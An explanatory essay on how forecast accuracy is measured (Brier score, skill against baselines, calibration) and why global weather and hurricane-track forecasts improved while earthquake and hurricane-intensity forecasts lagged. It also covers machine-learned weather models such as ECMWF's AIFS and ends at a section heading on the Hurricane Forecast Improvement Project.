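# What makes a forecasting domain improve, and whether forecasting of AI capability and risk can

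## How to tell whether a field's forecasts have improved

Forecasting means stating what an outcome will be, or how likely it is, before it happens. Meteorologists, seismologists, economists and intelligence analysts all do it, with very different degrees of success. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that weather forecasts gained about one day of lead time per decade, so the six-day forecast of 2015 was as accurate as the five-day forecast of 2005. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reported in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that 2025 brought one of the most significant improvements of recent years.

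For earthquakes, by contrast, the US Geological Survey (USGS) says that no scientist has ever predicted a major one, and that it does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future. USGS gave almost word for word the same answer in October 2004, in *Can you predict earthquakes?*

The reason one field's forecasts improved while the other's did not is also relevant to newer kinds of forecasting, including forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do and the harm they may cause. But before explaining an improvement, we need to check carefully that it happened.

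### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

The USGS defines an earthquake prediction as one that gives the date and time, the location and the magnitude. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's page *Earthquake Prediction* also requires the probability of the event. This precision matters because people who claim to predict earthquakes tend to announce success whenever a tremor remotely fits, even if the location or magnitude was far off.

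A scoreable forecast has a defined event, a date or period, a probability or a quantity, and a rule for deciding afterwards what happened. The recorded outcome is the question's resolution. In 1884, for example, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether each of 18 districts would see tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that a tornado forecast counted as correct only if a funnel cloud appeared and its path lay clearly inside the district during the forecast period. The rule was sound, but his observations were incomplete. Finley had reports from just over 800 stations and conceded that they could not cover the territory, so some tornadoes may have been recorded as "no tornado".

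The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and wind speed every six hours. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Center compares every forecast after the season with a "best track", a smoothed reconstruction of the storm's path. If forecasters issue a special advisory between the regular ones, the original forecast stays in the record, so they can't improve their score by revising it late. The best track can still differ by five or ten miles from a well-observed hurricane's actual position at a given hour.

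### The Brier score

For events that either happen or do not, the usual measure comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

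Lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever the weather does. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles every figure.)

Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to state the probabilities they believe. Brier worried that they would study the scoring system instead of the weather and shade their forecasts to suit it. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If they state a probability of p, their expected score is 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p², which is lowest, and so best, at 0.21, when p is 0.7. Claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. Without the squares, the expected score would be 0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p, which keeps falling all the way to p = 1, so the forecaster would score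 better by exaggerating. Kolassa makes the same point about absolute errors in *The Brier score and its decomposition*.

### Skill and baselines

A Brier score means little alone. Brier's paper works through ten actual rain forecasts that score about 0.095 on the scale used above. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a person with no ability to tell one day from another, but who somehow knew that proportion, could have said 30% each time and scored 0.21. That simple rule is a baseline, and skill is the percentage by which the forecast beats it:

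skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For the ten rain forecasts, this gives 100 × (0.21 − 0.095) / 0.21, or about 55%. Zero means the forecasts were no better than the baseline, and a negative figure means they were worse.

The formula works equally well for forecasts of quantities. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the Hurricane Center's 48-hour forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of 53.4 nautical miles (about 99 km). The center's baseline is CLIPER5, a statistical model that extrapolates from a storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms, without using any information about the present state of the atmosphere. CLIPER5 missed by an average of 190.6 nautical miles, so the skill of the center's forecasts was 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72%.

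### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The Hurricane Center checks this for its outlooks on whether a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. Its two-day outlooks for the Atlantic in 2025 were generally well calibrated, but the lower probabilities (10–30%) in its seven-day outlooks were too low, since cyclones formed more often than forecast.

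Calibration is a virtue that a forecaster can have while knowing nothing of use. The person who says 30% every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, and no listener can tell from the forecast when to carry an umbrella. The arithmetic shows why. When forecasts take only a few distinct values, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − separation + uncertainty

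Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Separation is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency, so it is large when the forecaster sorts likely cases from unlikely ones. (Statisticians call it "resolution", which is unrelated to the resolution of a question.) Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself. It depends only on the events and measures how hard the task was.

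In Kolassa's example of 64 forecasts and 30 events, the score of 0.199 equals miscalibration (0.012) minus separation (0.061) plus uncertainty (0.249), apart from a small rounding difference. A forecaster who always states the long-run average has zero miscalibration and zero separation, and so zero skill.

Brier also tabulated 85 rain forecasts that showed the reverse problem. Rain became steadily more frequent as the stated probability rose, but it followed only about half of the forecasts of 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wet days from dry ones but were overconfident. Replacing their stated probabilities with the observed frequencies would largely correct this, but it would not help forecasters who cannot make that distinction at all.

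A forecast can be accurate without being useful. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, whose guide the World Meteorological Organization hosts, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but which nobody needs.

### Better numbers without better forecasting

The most common mistake is to credit forecasters with improvement that came from an easy year. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, the Hurricane Center's 48-hour track error averaged a record low of 42.4 nautical miles, 20% below the average of 53.2 over the previous five years. But the error of the baseline model, CLIPER5, also fell by 11%, which means that the storms were more predictable than usual. If the forecasters' error had kept its old ratio to the baseline's, it would still have fallen to about 47 nautical miles, so easier storms account for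 roughly half of the gain. Atlantic wind speeds were harder to forecast that year. The 48-hour error rose by 37%, but the baseline's rose by 40%, so skill, the percentage by which forecasts beat the baseline, rose slightly from 39.4% to 40.7%.

This correction works only to the extent that the baseline tracks difficulty, and critics have argued that CLIPER5 tracks it badly. In reply, Cangialosi and colleagues cite an unpublished in-house study of 1990–2009, in which CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in the official track errors at 24 hours, 40% at 72 hours and 23% at 120 hours. Some of the unexplained variance presumably reflects forecasters' progress over those two decades. Still, the adjustment for easy and hard years looks much more reliable at one day than at five.

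Another way to make the adjustment, used by ECMWF, is to compare the scores of its current forecasts with those of forecasts from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. ERA5 uses one fixed version of the model, so changes in its scores come mainly from the atmosphere. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three-day position error for tropical cyclones reached a record low of just under 150 km. But the error relative to ERA5 had been roughly flat for several years, and the paper attributes the record partly to a more predictable season.

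Forecasts can also improve without their errors shrinking, if the years being forecast become harder to predict. Zarnowitz (1992), in *The Record and Improvability of Economic Forecasting*, found no trend in the average errors of annual US forecasts between 1953 and 1984. For real growth, the error was 1.2 percentage points in 1959–67 and 1.0 in 1977–84. Between the same periods, the error of a naive rule, which predicts that next year's growth will equal the average of the last four years, rose from 1.7 points to 3.2. The forecasts' error was therefore about 30% smaller than the rule's in the first period and about 70% smaller in the second. Zarnowitz concluded only that the forecasts "may have actually improved". That caution seems right, because a four-year average does badly whenever the economy swings, so beating it by more in a turbulent decade may not take much more insight.

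The second mistake is to judge forecasts against a weak baseline, or none, as Finley did. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct, but within two months G. K. Gilbert pointed out that saying "no tornado" every time would have been correct in 98.2% of cases. The percentage of correct forecasts was the wrong measure for a rare event. Finley's warnings did carry information, because tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 warnings but occurred in only 1.8% of cases overall.

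Subtler versions of this problem arise when the baseline lumps unlike cases together. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research illustrates this by citing work by Hamill and Juras. Suppose it rains on 80% of days in one town and never rains in another. The average over both is 40%, and a baseline that always states 40% scores 0.24. A forecaster who always states 80% for the first town and zero for the second scores 0.08. This gives the forecaster a skill of 67% for knowing how often it rains in each town, without knowing anything about any particular day.

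Changing the baseline also changes the measured skill. In 2006 the Hurricane Center adopted a stricter baseline for wind speed. In the Atlantic, the new baseline's errors were about 5–15% lower than the old one's for forecasts up to three days ahead. A forecast with an error of 60 has a skill of 40% against a baseline with an error of 100, but 33% against one with an error of 90.

The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) distinguishes two comparisons that seismologists make. Comparing a model with pure randomness shows how much structure it has captured in total, while comparing it with the best existing model shows how much it adds. The best existing model is usually from the ETAS family, in which each earthquake temporarily raises the chance of others nearby. A model can do much better than randomness even if the field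 has made no recent progress.

Scores also shift when the questions change. The Hurricane Center's average 48-hour Atlantic track error for 2025 was 53.4 nautical miles over 148 forecasts, but 49.2 over the 135 it could use to compare itself with a set of computer models. Dropping 13 forecasts lowered the error by 8%, though the forecasters and the season were the same. For this reason the Center compares models only on identical cases. The problem is worse in forecasting tournaments, because organisers write new questions each year. If half of the events asked about happen, a forecaster who says 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. If only 5% happen, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores 0.0475 with no more skill.

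### Three kinds of improvement

Forecasts can get better in several ways, the simplest of which is a lower error at a fixed horizon. Haiden and colleagues track the error of the six-day forecast of the large-scale air flow about five kilometres up, and it recently reached its lowest value yet in both hemispheres. In the northern hemisphere, this happened even though the error of a "no change" forecast rose.

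Forecasters can also reach the same accuracy further ahead. ECMWF measures this by the number of days until the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal drops below 80%. The "one day per decade" reported by Bauer and colleagues is this kind of gain. Over decades, this measure has improved along with error at a fixed lead time, but in the 2025 evaluation the six-day error fell to a record low while the 80% horizon showed no clear improvement. Haiden and colleagues attribute this partly to variation within and between years, which makes the trend harder to see.

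The remaining kind of improvement is stating uncertainty more accurately. Weather centres run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points and model settings. In a well-tuned ensemble, the spread among the members matches the typical error of their average. ECMWF's ensemble for cyclone positions was slightly too narrow for a few years and then slightly too wide in the most recent season. The Hurricane Center uses a simpler method for its forecast cone, drawing circles just large enough to contain two-thirds of its official errors from the previous five years. Forecasters could learn to state their uncertainty accurately without reducing their errors, and that would still be progress for someone deciding whether to evacuate.

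### Candidate explanations

The textbook chapter *Why does forecasting fail?* lists what makes a quantity forecastable: an understanding of what drives it, plenty of data, little noise, a short horizon, a future that resembles the past, and no feedback from the forecast to the outcome. Why a field's forecasts improve over time is a slightly different question, and six possible explanations are worth testing against the record.

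- Frequent verification: forecasters who compare forecasts with outcomes every day find their errors quickly and can test remedies.
- Stable dynamics: if the same laws or habits govern the system from one decade to the next, lessons from old errors remain valid.
- Observability: the better people can measure the present state of a system, the better the starting point for a forecast.
- Ensembles: combining varied model runs, models or people cancels some of their separate errors and shows how far to trust the result.
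- Sustained investment: decades of spending on instruments, computers and staff allow small gains to accumulate.
- Absence of reflexivity: forecasting is easier where publication leaves the outcome alone, unlike a currency market, where a forecast rise leads people to buy.

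## Global weather forecasting: about one day of range gained per decade

Weather forecasting meets all six conditions. Forecasts can be checked every day, the laws of physics stay the same, satellites observe the whole globe, forecasting centres run ensembles, governments have paid for all of this for decades, and forecasts do not affect the weather. The field's success alone therefore cannot show which condition matters most, but progress was faster in some periods and places than in others, and those differences provide some evidence.

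### The record

The usual measure of a global forecast is the anomaly correlation. Forecasters take the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about five kilometres up, at many points on the map. At each point they subtract the normal value for that place and time of year, once from the forecast and once from the analysis, which is the best estimate of what actually happened. They then correlate the two sets of departures, f and a:

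anomaly correlation = Σ(f × a) / √(Σf² × Σa²)

Suppose the forecast departures from normal at four places are +60, −40, +20 and −40 metres, and the actual ones are +40, −60, +40 and −20. The products add up to 6,400 and each set of squares to 7,200, so the correlation is 6,400 / 7,200, or 0.89. Because the normal values are subtracted first, forecasters get no credit for knowing that winter differs from summer. Doubling every forecast departure would leave the correlation at 0.89, which is why centres also report the size of their errors.

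According to ECMWF's user guide, the forecast positions of weather systems no longer have value when the score is below 0.6. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that ECMWF's single forecasts stayed above that level for seven days in the late 1980s and for about ten days, at best, three decades later. That gain matches the one day per decade that Bauer and colleagues found for forecasts three to ten days ahead. The user guide gives a lower figure of eight or nine days for a typical single forecast.

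Bad forecasts also became rarer. The share of ECMWF's five-day forecasts for Europe that scored below 0.6 fell from 36% in the first year of daily forecasting, which began in 1980, to 19% in the year to August 1991 and 6% in the year to August 2001 (Simmons and Hollingsworth, 2001, *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*). Haiden and colleagues report that the share of ensemble forecasts with large errors in near-ground temperature has fallen from about 7% to 3% over the last 20 years.

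The newest scores continue the trend. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that a model revision in November 2024 improved ECMWF's medium-range scores outside the tropics by several percent. The gain in the ensemble's upper-air forecasts was the largest from a single upgrade since 2011. Forecasts for the second week are still improving, but the trend in weeks three and four is only marginally significant.

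### The forecasting cycle

At the start of the twentieth century, Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather using physics, by measuring the present state of the atmosphere and then solving the equations that govern how it changes. This approach is called numerical weather prediction. Researchers in Princeton made the first computer forecasts in 1950, for weather that had already happened, and a group in Stockholm made the first real-time ones in 1954. Forecasters now repeat the steps in a cycle.

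A forecast starts with observations. ECMWF receives about 800 million a day and makes about 60 million available to its model after quality checks, according to *From space to forecast* (2026). Most come from around 90 satellite instruments, which measure radiation and so give only indirect evidence of temperature and humidity. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys supply the rest, and help researchers detect biases in the satellite data.

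Even this many observations leave gaps, so the centre merges them with its previous forecast for the same hours, weighting each source by its reliability. Meteorologists call this step data assimilation. Suppose the previous forecast gave a temperature of 10°C with an error variance of 1, and a thermometer reads 12°C with an error variance of 4. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives (10/1 + 12/4) / (1/1 + 1/4), or 10.4°C. The error variance of this estimate is 0.8, lower than that of either source.

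ECMWF uses a similar method, four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), for the whole atmosphere at once. It searches for the starting state that best fits both the previous forecast and all the observations across a window of several hours. The next forecast starts from the result, called the analysis.

The model then calculates how that state will change, using equations for the motion of air, the conservation of mass and energy, and the relation between pressure, temperature and density. In 2015 ECMWF's highest-resolution model divided the globe into two million columns and simulated ten days of weather in 1,440 ten-minute steps. Approximate formulas represent processes too small for the grid, such as individual storm clouds.

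After issuing the forecast, the centre compares it with later analyses and station reports, and researchers can often trace an error to its source. Bauer and colleagues describe a six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 that had large errors over Europe. Researchers traced the errors to a likely origin in the tropical East Pacific, where wind observations were scarce. When they reran the forecast while holding that area close to the analysis, the error over Europe fell by about half.

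Such findings feed into the next version of the model. ECMWF's latest, Cycle 50r1, changes the treatment of storm clouds because in earlier versions too much heavy rain stayed in one place. It was judged ready for implementation in September 2025 (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) and went live on 12 May 2026 after further testing, including by users (ECMWF, 2026).

### Testing changes on past weather

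Researchers test a change to a weather model by running the old and new versions on past dates and scoring both. A year of past dates yields 365 verified forecasts, so a centre can learn faster than if it had to wait for new weather to judge each change. This re-forecasting works because the same physical laws applied then, and because a different forecast would not have changed the weather. ECMWF also re-forecasts the last 20 years with its current model to establish what weather is normal for that model, then measures departures from it.

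Researchers can tune a model to past cases and gain nothing on new ones. Simmons and Hollingsworth checked for this by adding up the gains that ECMWF had measured in trials of each change between November 1997 and November 2000, then working out what the errors should have been if those gains had carried over exactly to new forecasts. The actual errors agreed closely. Over four years, the average one-day error in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface fell from 13.4 to 9.1 metres in the northern hemisphere and from 19.7 to 10.7 metres in the southern, and very little of this can have come from easier weather.

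Gains in trials do not always show up so clearly in later forecasts. On another occasion, the measured skill of ECMWF's main forecast stopped improving for a time, even though several new versions had done better in tests. ECMWF investigated and suggested changes in the predictability of the atmosphere as one possible reason.

### Chaos and the limit of prediction

Two almost identical states of the atmosphere grow apart until they are no more alike than two random days from the same season. While the difference is small, it doubles at a fairly regular interval, T, so an initial error e0 grows like this:

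e(t) = e0 × 2^(t/T)

Simmons and Hollingsworth's estimates of the error-doubling time T for the northern hemisphere mostly lie between 1.3 and 1.8 days. Suppose T is 1.5 days, the analysis is wrong by 5 metres, and a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches 80 metres. The error must double four times to reach that limit, which takes 6 days. If better observations halve the initial error to 2.5 metres, the error must double five times, which takes 7.5 days. Each halving of the initial error therefore extends the useful range of the forecast by T.

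This law roughly matches the historical record. Between the winters of 1981 and 2001, ECMWF's one-day errors in the northern hemisphere fell by about 60%. That is 1.3 halvings, which at 1.5 days of range per halving gives a gain of about two days in two decades.

The law fails for large errors, because two states of the atmosphere can only differ so much. It also fails for very small ones, which grow faster. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a fuller equation, in which ε is the error variance as a share of its maximum:

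dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

The factor (1 − ε) stops the growth as ε approaches 1. The term aε produces the regular doubling. The constant b represents errors that spread to larger scales from small-scale processes, such as storm clouds, however accurate the starting point. While ε is small, ε + b/a grows exponentially, so the forecast behaves as if its initial error were b/a larger than it is. Once forecasters have reduced the initial error well below b/a, further reductions add almost nothing to the forecast's range.

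*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) argues that if the growth rate of errors rises fast enough as the errors get smaller, the forecast horizon is finite, however small the initial error. For example, if the first halving of the initial error added 1.5 days of range and each further halving added half as much as the one before, even perfect measurements would add only 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 3 days.

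To estimate the limit of predictability, Zhang and colleagues ran sets of ten forecasts with ECMWF's model from six dates in December 2015 and June 2016. The starting states differed by as much as the real uncertainty in the analysis in one version, and by a tenth as much in the other. The runs became as different as random weather after 10–12 days in the first version and 14–15 days in the second, so a tenfold improvement in the starting conditions would gain three to five days. They also estimate that halving the initial error would gain about two days. If each further halving gained as much, a tenfold improvement would gain 6.6 days rather than three to five, so the returns are already diminishing.

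The limit is shorter for features under 200 km across, at less than three days. Two runs with a finer-resolution American model gave similar results, but all of these estimates assume that the models reproduce how errors grow in the real atmosphere.

Other researchers have found similar room for progress. Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022) found in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather* that rapid error growth in clouds sets the ultimate limit on predictability but, on average, matters little at today's level of uncertainty. Craig and Selz put the limit about a week beyond current forecasts in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, and they see the most potential for improvement in data assimilation. At one day per decade, progress could continue for several decades.

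Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model from Google DeepMind. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the initial conditions until GraphCast's forecast matched the next 14 days of weather as closely as possible. This cut the ten-day error by 86%. In 61 cases fitted to 32 days of weather, the forecasts still had some skill at day 33.

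Forecasters cannot do this in real time, because it requires knowing the weather that follows. The result is also weaker evidence against the limit than it first appears. After day 14, when the fitting stopped, errors grew at about the usual rate and the advantage disappeared near day 30, much as they would in a good forecast started on day 14. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by only 21% at best, so much of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's faults. GraphCast's grid in these tests was also too coarse to represent the storms in which small errors grow fastest.

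### Ensembles of perturbed forecasts

Because errors grow faster on some days than others, a single forecast gives little idea of how far to trust it. ECMWF's ensemble therefore adds 50 runs to the main forecast, and their starting conditions differ by about as much as the likely error in the estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Some of these differences come from repeating the data assimilation with small variations, and others from calculating which disturbances would grow fastest. The centre also randomly varies uncertain parts of the model's physics.

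If 40 of the 50 runs produce rain, forecasters can start from a probability of 80% and adjust it for known biases. The spread among the runs also indicates how predictable the weather is. Haiden and colleagues check this by grouping forecasts with similar spread and calculating each group's average error. Spread is only a moderate guide to error one day ahead but a good one six days ahead.

Averaging the runs also gives a more accurate single forecast. ECMWF's user guide shows that the ensemble average on day nine scores as well as an individual perturbed run on day seven. In a well-tuned ensemble, averaging helps because the real weather behaves like one more run. If the runs vary around their average with variance σ², the real weather does too, so the average has an expected squared error of σ². An individual run deviates from the average independently of the real weather, so its expected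 squared error is 2σ².

This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of averaging, since the unperturbed forecast starts from a better analysis than the perturbed ones and trails the average by only one or two days. The average also smooths away detail and can hide a severe storm that appears in a few runs, so forecasters need the whole range of runs to issue warnings. ECMWF's Extreme Forecast Index compares that range with the model's normal climate, and its skill at identifying unusually strong winds four days ahead recently reached a record high.

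### Where the gains came from

Bauer and colleagues warn that the contributions are hard to separate because they reinforce one another. A better model provides a better first guess for data assimilation. Assimilation can then use more observations, which improve the forecast again.

Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, tried to separate the sources of improvement by comparing operational forecasts with forecasts from ERA-Interim, the reconstruction of past weather that preceded ERA5. Because ERA-Interim uses a fixed model, its forecasts improve over the years only through additional observations. Using this comparison and an error-growth equation, they concluded that improvements to the model contributed most over 30 years, that better initial conditions contributed a lot around 2000, and that the growing supply of observations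 contributed less. ERA-Interim covers only the satellite era, so the study cannot measure how much forecasts gained when satellites first arrived.

In the early 1980s, a three-day forecast for the southern hemisphere was only slightly better than a five-day forecast for the northern hemisphere, because the south had few ground stations, balloons and aircraft. ECMWF produced both forecasts with the same model and computers, and verified both every day. By 2001 the gap had almost closed. Southern forecasts gained a day of range in the three years after ECMWF introduced 4D-Var in November 1997 and began to make fuller use of satellite measurements.

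The gap persisted despite frequent verification because the southern hemisphere also needed good observations and a method that could use them. It is less clear how much each contributed, since new satellite instruments arrived during the same period.

Computing power contributed to nearly every other improvement. Finer grids, 4D-Var and ensembles all depend on faster computers, so the separate contribution of computing is hard to measure. Bauer and colleagues estimate that computing power grew about tenfold every five years from the 1980s, or a millionfold over 30 years. Forecasts gained about three days of range in that time. Ensembles directly explain little of the gain of one day per decade, because that figure describes single forecasts. Their main contribution was to show how uncertain a forecast is, although ECMWF now also uses an ensemble to estimate errors within data assimilation.

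Improvements are also smaller at longer range. Among many other changes, the November 2024 revision began to feed temperature readings from weather stations into 4D-Var by day and night. In the northern winter, temperature forecasts improved by 11% one day ahead but by only 2% ten days ahead.

### Machine-learned weather models

Since 2023, ECMWF has also run models that learn to forecast from past weather without solving the equations of physics. ECMWF trained one of these, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), first on ERA5 data for 1979–2018 and then on its own operational analyses, according to *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of such models during the South Asian monsoon. During training, the model predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. For a ten-day forecast, the model makes 40 six-hour predictions in a row,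 using each as the input to the next.

ECMWF began issuing operational forecasts from its machine-learned model, AIFS, in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS errors in the medium range are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics-based model. For rain, the gain is equivalent to half a day to a day of forecast range. For the large-scale flow, Haiden and colleagues report that machine-learned models lead by about a third of a day, while *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports 12 to 24 hours for a revised version. At the historical rate of about one day per decade, a third of a day equals about three years of progress and a full day about ten.

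Later models have extended these gains. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026) introduces Laxmi, which learned from satellite estimates of rainfall. One day ahead, its error was about 20% lower than that of both AIFS and the physics-based model. Error was measured by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities by summing it over every possible threshold. Laxmi had an advantage because the test used the same kind of satellite estimates as its training. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes a version of AIFS that matches the physics-based system two to six weeks ahead.

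AI models' lead over physics-based ones does not hold everywhere. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared ensemble forecasts of wind speed with measurements at weather stations and found that, before any statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble was substantially better at every horizon. But ECMWF's advisory committee noted that AIFS was ahead for wind, especially over Europe and flat terrain, so the result seems to depend on the model version, the place and the scoring method.

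Extremes are a more persistent weakness. Suppose a storm will bring winds of either 40 or 10 metres per second, with equal probability. A forecast of 25 has an expected squared error of 225, while a forecast of 40 has an expected squared error of 450. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore predict 25, a wind speed that will not occur. Training on the CRPS avoids this problem, because an ensemble scores better when half of its runs show each outcome. But AIFS still makes tropical cyclones too weak, even though it predicts their positions better than the physics-based model. Very rare events are also hard to learn from a few decades of examples.

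These models depend heavily on the older system. ERA5, their main training data, combines decades of observations with a physics-based model through data assimilation. AIFS also starts each forecast from an analysis made with 4D-Var. Haiden and colleagues found that the lead of machine-learned models tends to shrink over time unless developers retrain them on recent analyses. ECMWF is now producing ERA6, a successor to ERA5 that will cover more than 75 years, with the first parts due towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

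Researchers are trying to remove part of this dependence. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP, a prototype that learns and forecasts directly from observations, without a physics-based analysis. It takes in the latest 30 hours of measurements and can produce a forecast within minutes of new ones arriving. It still needs the long record of past observations, and in real time it must handle gaps, delays and faulty readings that researchers could clean up in historical data.

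## Hurricane track and intensity: same agency, same feedback, different progress

Hurricanes allow a closer comparison of the possible explanations than global weather does. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts both a storm's track (the path of its center) and its intensity (its highest sustained wind speed) every six hours, and checks both against the same post-storm record, called the best track. Yet for decades track forecasts improved while intensity forecasts hardly did.

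### The record since the 1970s

The average error of the Center's Atlantic track forecasts has fallen by about two-thirds since the 1970s (Cangialosi, Blake and colleagues, 2020, *Recent Progress in Tropical Cyclone Intensity Forecasting at the National Hurricane Center*). Five-day track forecasts in the 2010s were about as accurate as 36-hour forecasts in the 1970s (DeMaria, 2020, *The Impact of Tropical Cyclone Research on Operational Forecasting*).

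Intensity errors, by contrast, dropped only slightly from the 1970s through the 2000s. The 2020 study gives these averages for the Atlantic, in knots (one knot is 1.85 km/h):

| Horizon | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 9.8 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| 48 hours | 15.3 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| 72 hours | 18.8 | 18.3 | 13.8 |
| 120 hours | no forecasts | 21.0 | 15.2 |

At 48 hours, the difference between the 1990s and the 2000s is within the margin of error, but the drop in the 2010s is statistically significant.

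Skill in forecasting intensity rose earlier than the errors fell. The baseline is Decay-SHIFOR5, a statistical model that uses a storm's recent behavior and the history of past storms. Official forecasts beat it by an average of 9.4% in the 1990s, 15.7% in the 2000s and 23.9% in the 2010s. The early rise is not a like-for-like comparison, because the Center began issuing four- and five-day forecasts in 2001. The 1990s figure covers forecasts 12 to 72 hours ahead, while the 2010s figure covers forecasts up to 120 hours ahead. The longer horizons may not distort the comparison much, since average skill in 2020–24 was about 35% with or without them.

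Intensity forecasts started with very little skill. In the 1990s the official forecast was more accurate than the baseline only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Why intensity was harder

Cangialosi (2021), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification*, compares a moving hurricane to a cork in a stream. The air currents that carry it extend over hundreds or thousands of miles, so instruments can measure them and global weather models can simulate them. General progress in weather forecasting therefore improved track forecasts too.

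Intensity depends on much smaller processes, a few miles to tens of miles across. Many of them occur in and around the eyewall, the ring of storms surrounding the eye. Hurricane Center staff wrote in The Conversation in 2015 that the models of the early 1990s were far too coarse to simulate these processes, and that there were too few observations near the eyewall to give even a finer model accurate starting conditions. Forecasters at the time relied largely on instinct and experience.

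Better track forecasts improved intensity forecasts a little. A storm's highest winds typically drop by about half in the first 12 hours after its center moves inland, so a forecast that puts the center on the wrong side of the coast can get the intensity badly wrong. The 2020 study describes a test in which giving a statistical model the storm's actual track instead of the forecast one reduced its intensity errors by up to 30%. But from 2010 to 2019, the correlation between the Center's track and intensity errors was below 0.2 at every horizon.

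Frequent verification was therefore not enough to produce progress. For three decades, forecasters could see how large their intensity errors were, but they lacked the measurements and models to reduce them.

Any weakness in the feedback on intensity probably explains little of the stall. The best track contains only an estimate of a storm's peak winds, but 12-hour intensity forecasts in the 1990s missed those estimates by only 6.1 knots on average, so uncertainty in the record can't account for most of a 15-knot error two days ahead.

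### Better intensity models

The first useful models combined statistics with physics. SHIPS, which the Center used heavily from the 1990s, applies a regression based on past storms to a global model's forecast of the surrounding atmosphere. Between 1996 and 2006, SHIPS beat the baseline, a simple statistical rule, by 6.4%. The GFDL hurricane model, the Center's first to simulate intensity from physical equations, could not represent the storm's core and did 6.9% worse than the baseline.

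In 2007 the Center gained two more models, LGEM and HWRF. LGEM uses similar data to SHIPS but calculates intensity step by step, which suits storms that cross an island or move into a different environment. HWRF is a physics-based model with a fine grid that follows the storm. *Lifetime Performance of the Operational Hurricane Weather Research and Forecasting Model (HWRF)* (Alaka, Sippel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the spacing of its finest grid shrank from about 9 km in 2007 to 3 km in 2012 and 1.5 km in 2018. Developers also used observations to correct how the model mixed air near the surface. HWRF's intensity errors fell by 45–50% at many horizons between 2007 and 2022, though its early forecasts had little skill.

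More observations did not help until the model could use them. Aircraft collect measurements inside hurricanes, but when developers fed these into HWRF, the simulated storm sometimes weakened abruptly within 12 hours. This happened partly because HWRF used a global ensemble to determine how to spread the correction from each measurement, and that ensemble was too coarse to represent the core of a strong hurricane. In 2013 the developers began discarding low-level corrections within 150 km of the center of stronger storms. In 2017 they introduced an ensemble that could represent the core, and in 2019 they began using some of those corrections again. Even then, they only had enough computing power to run this method for one storm at a time.

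Combining models helped too, as it had earlier for track. In 2008 the Center began averaging four intensity models, and that season the average had more skill than any of the four. By 2015–19, HWRF was the most skillful of the three main individual models, at 23.7%, compared with 19.7% for LGEM and 18.5% for SHIPS.

### The Hurricane Forecast Improvement Project

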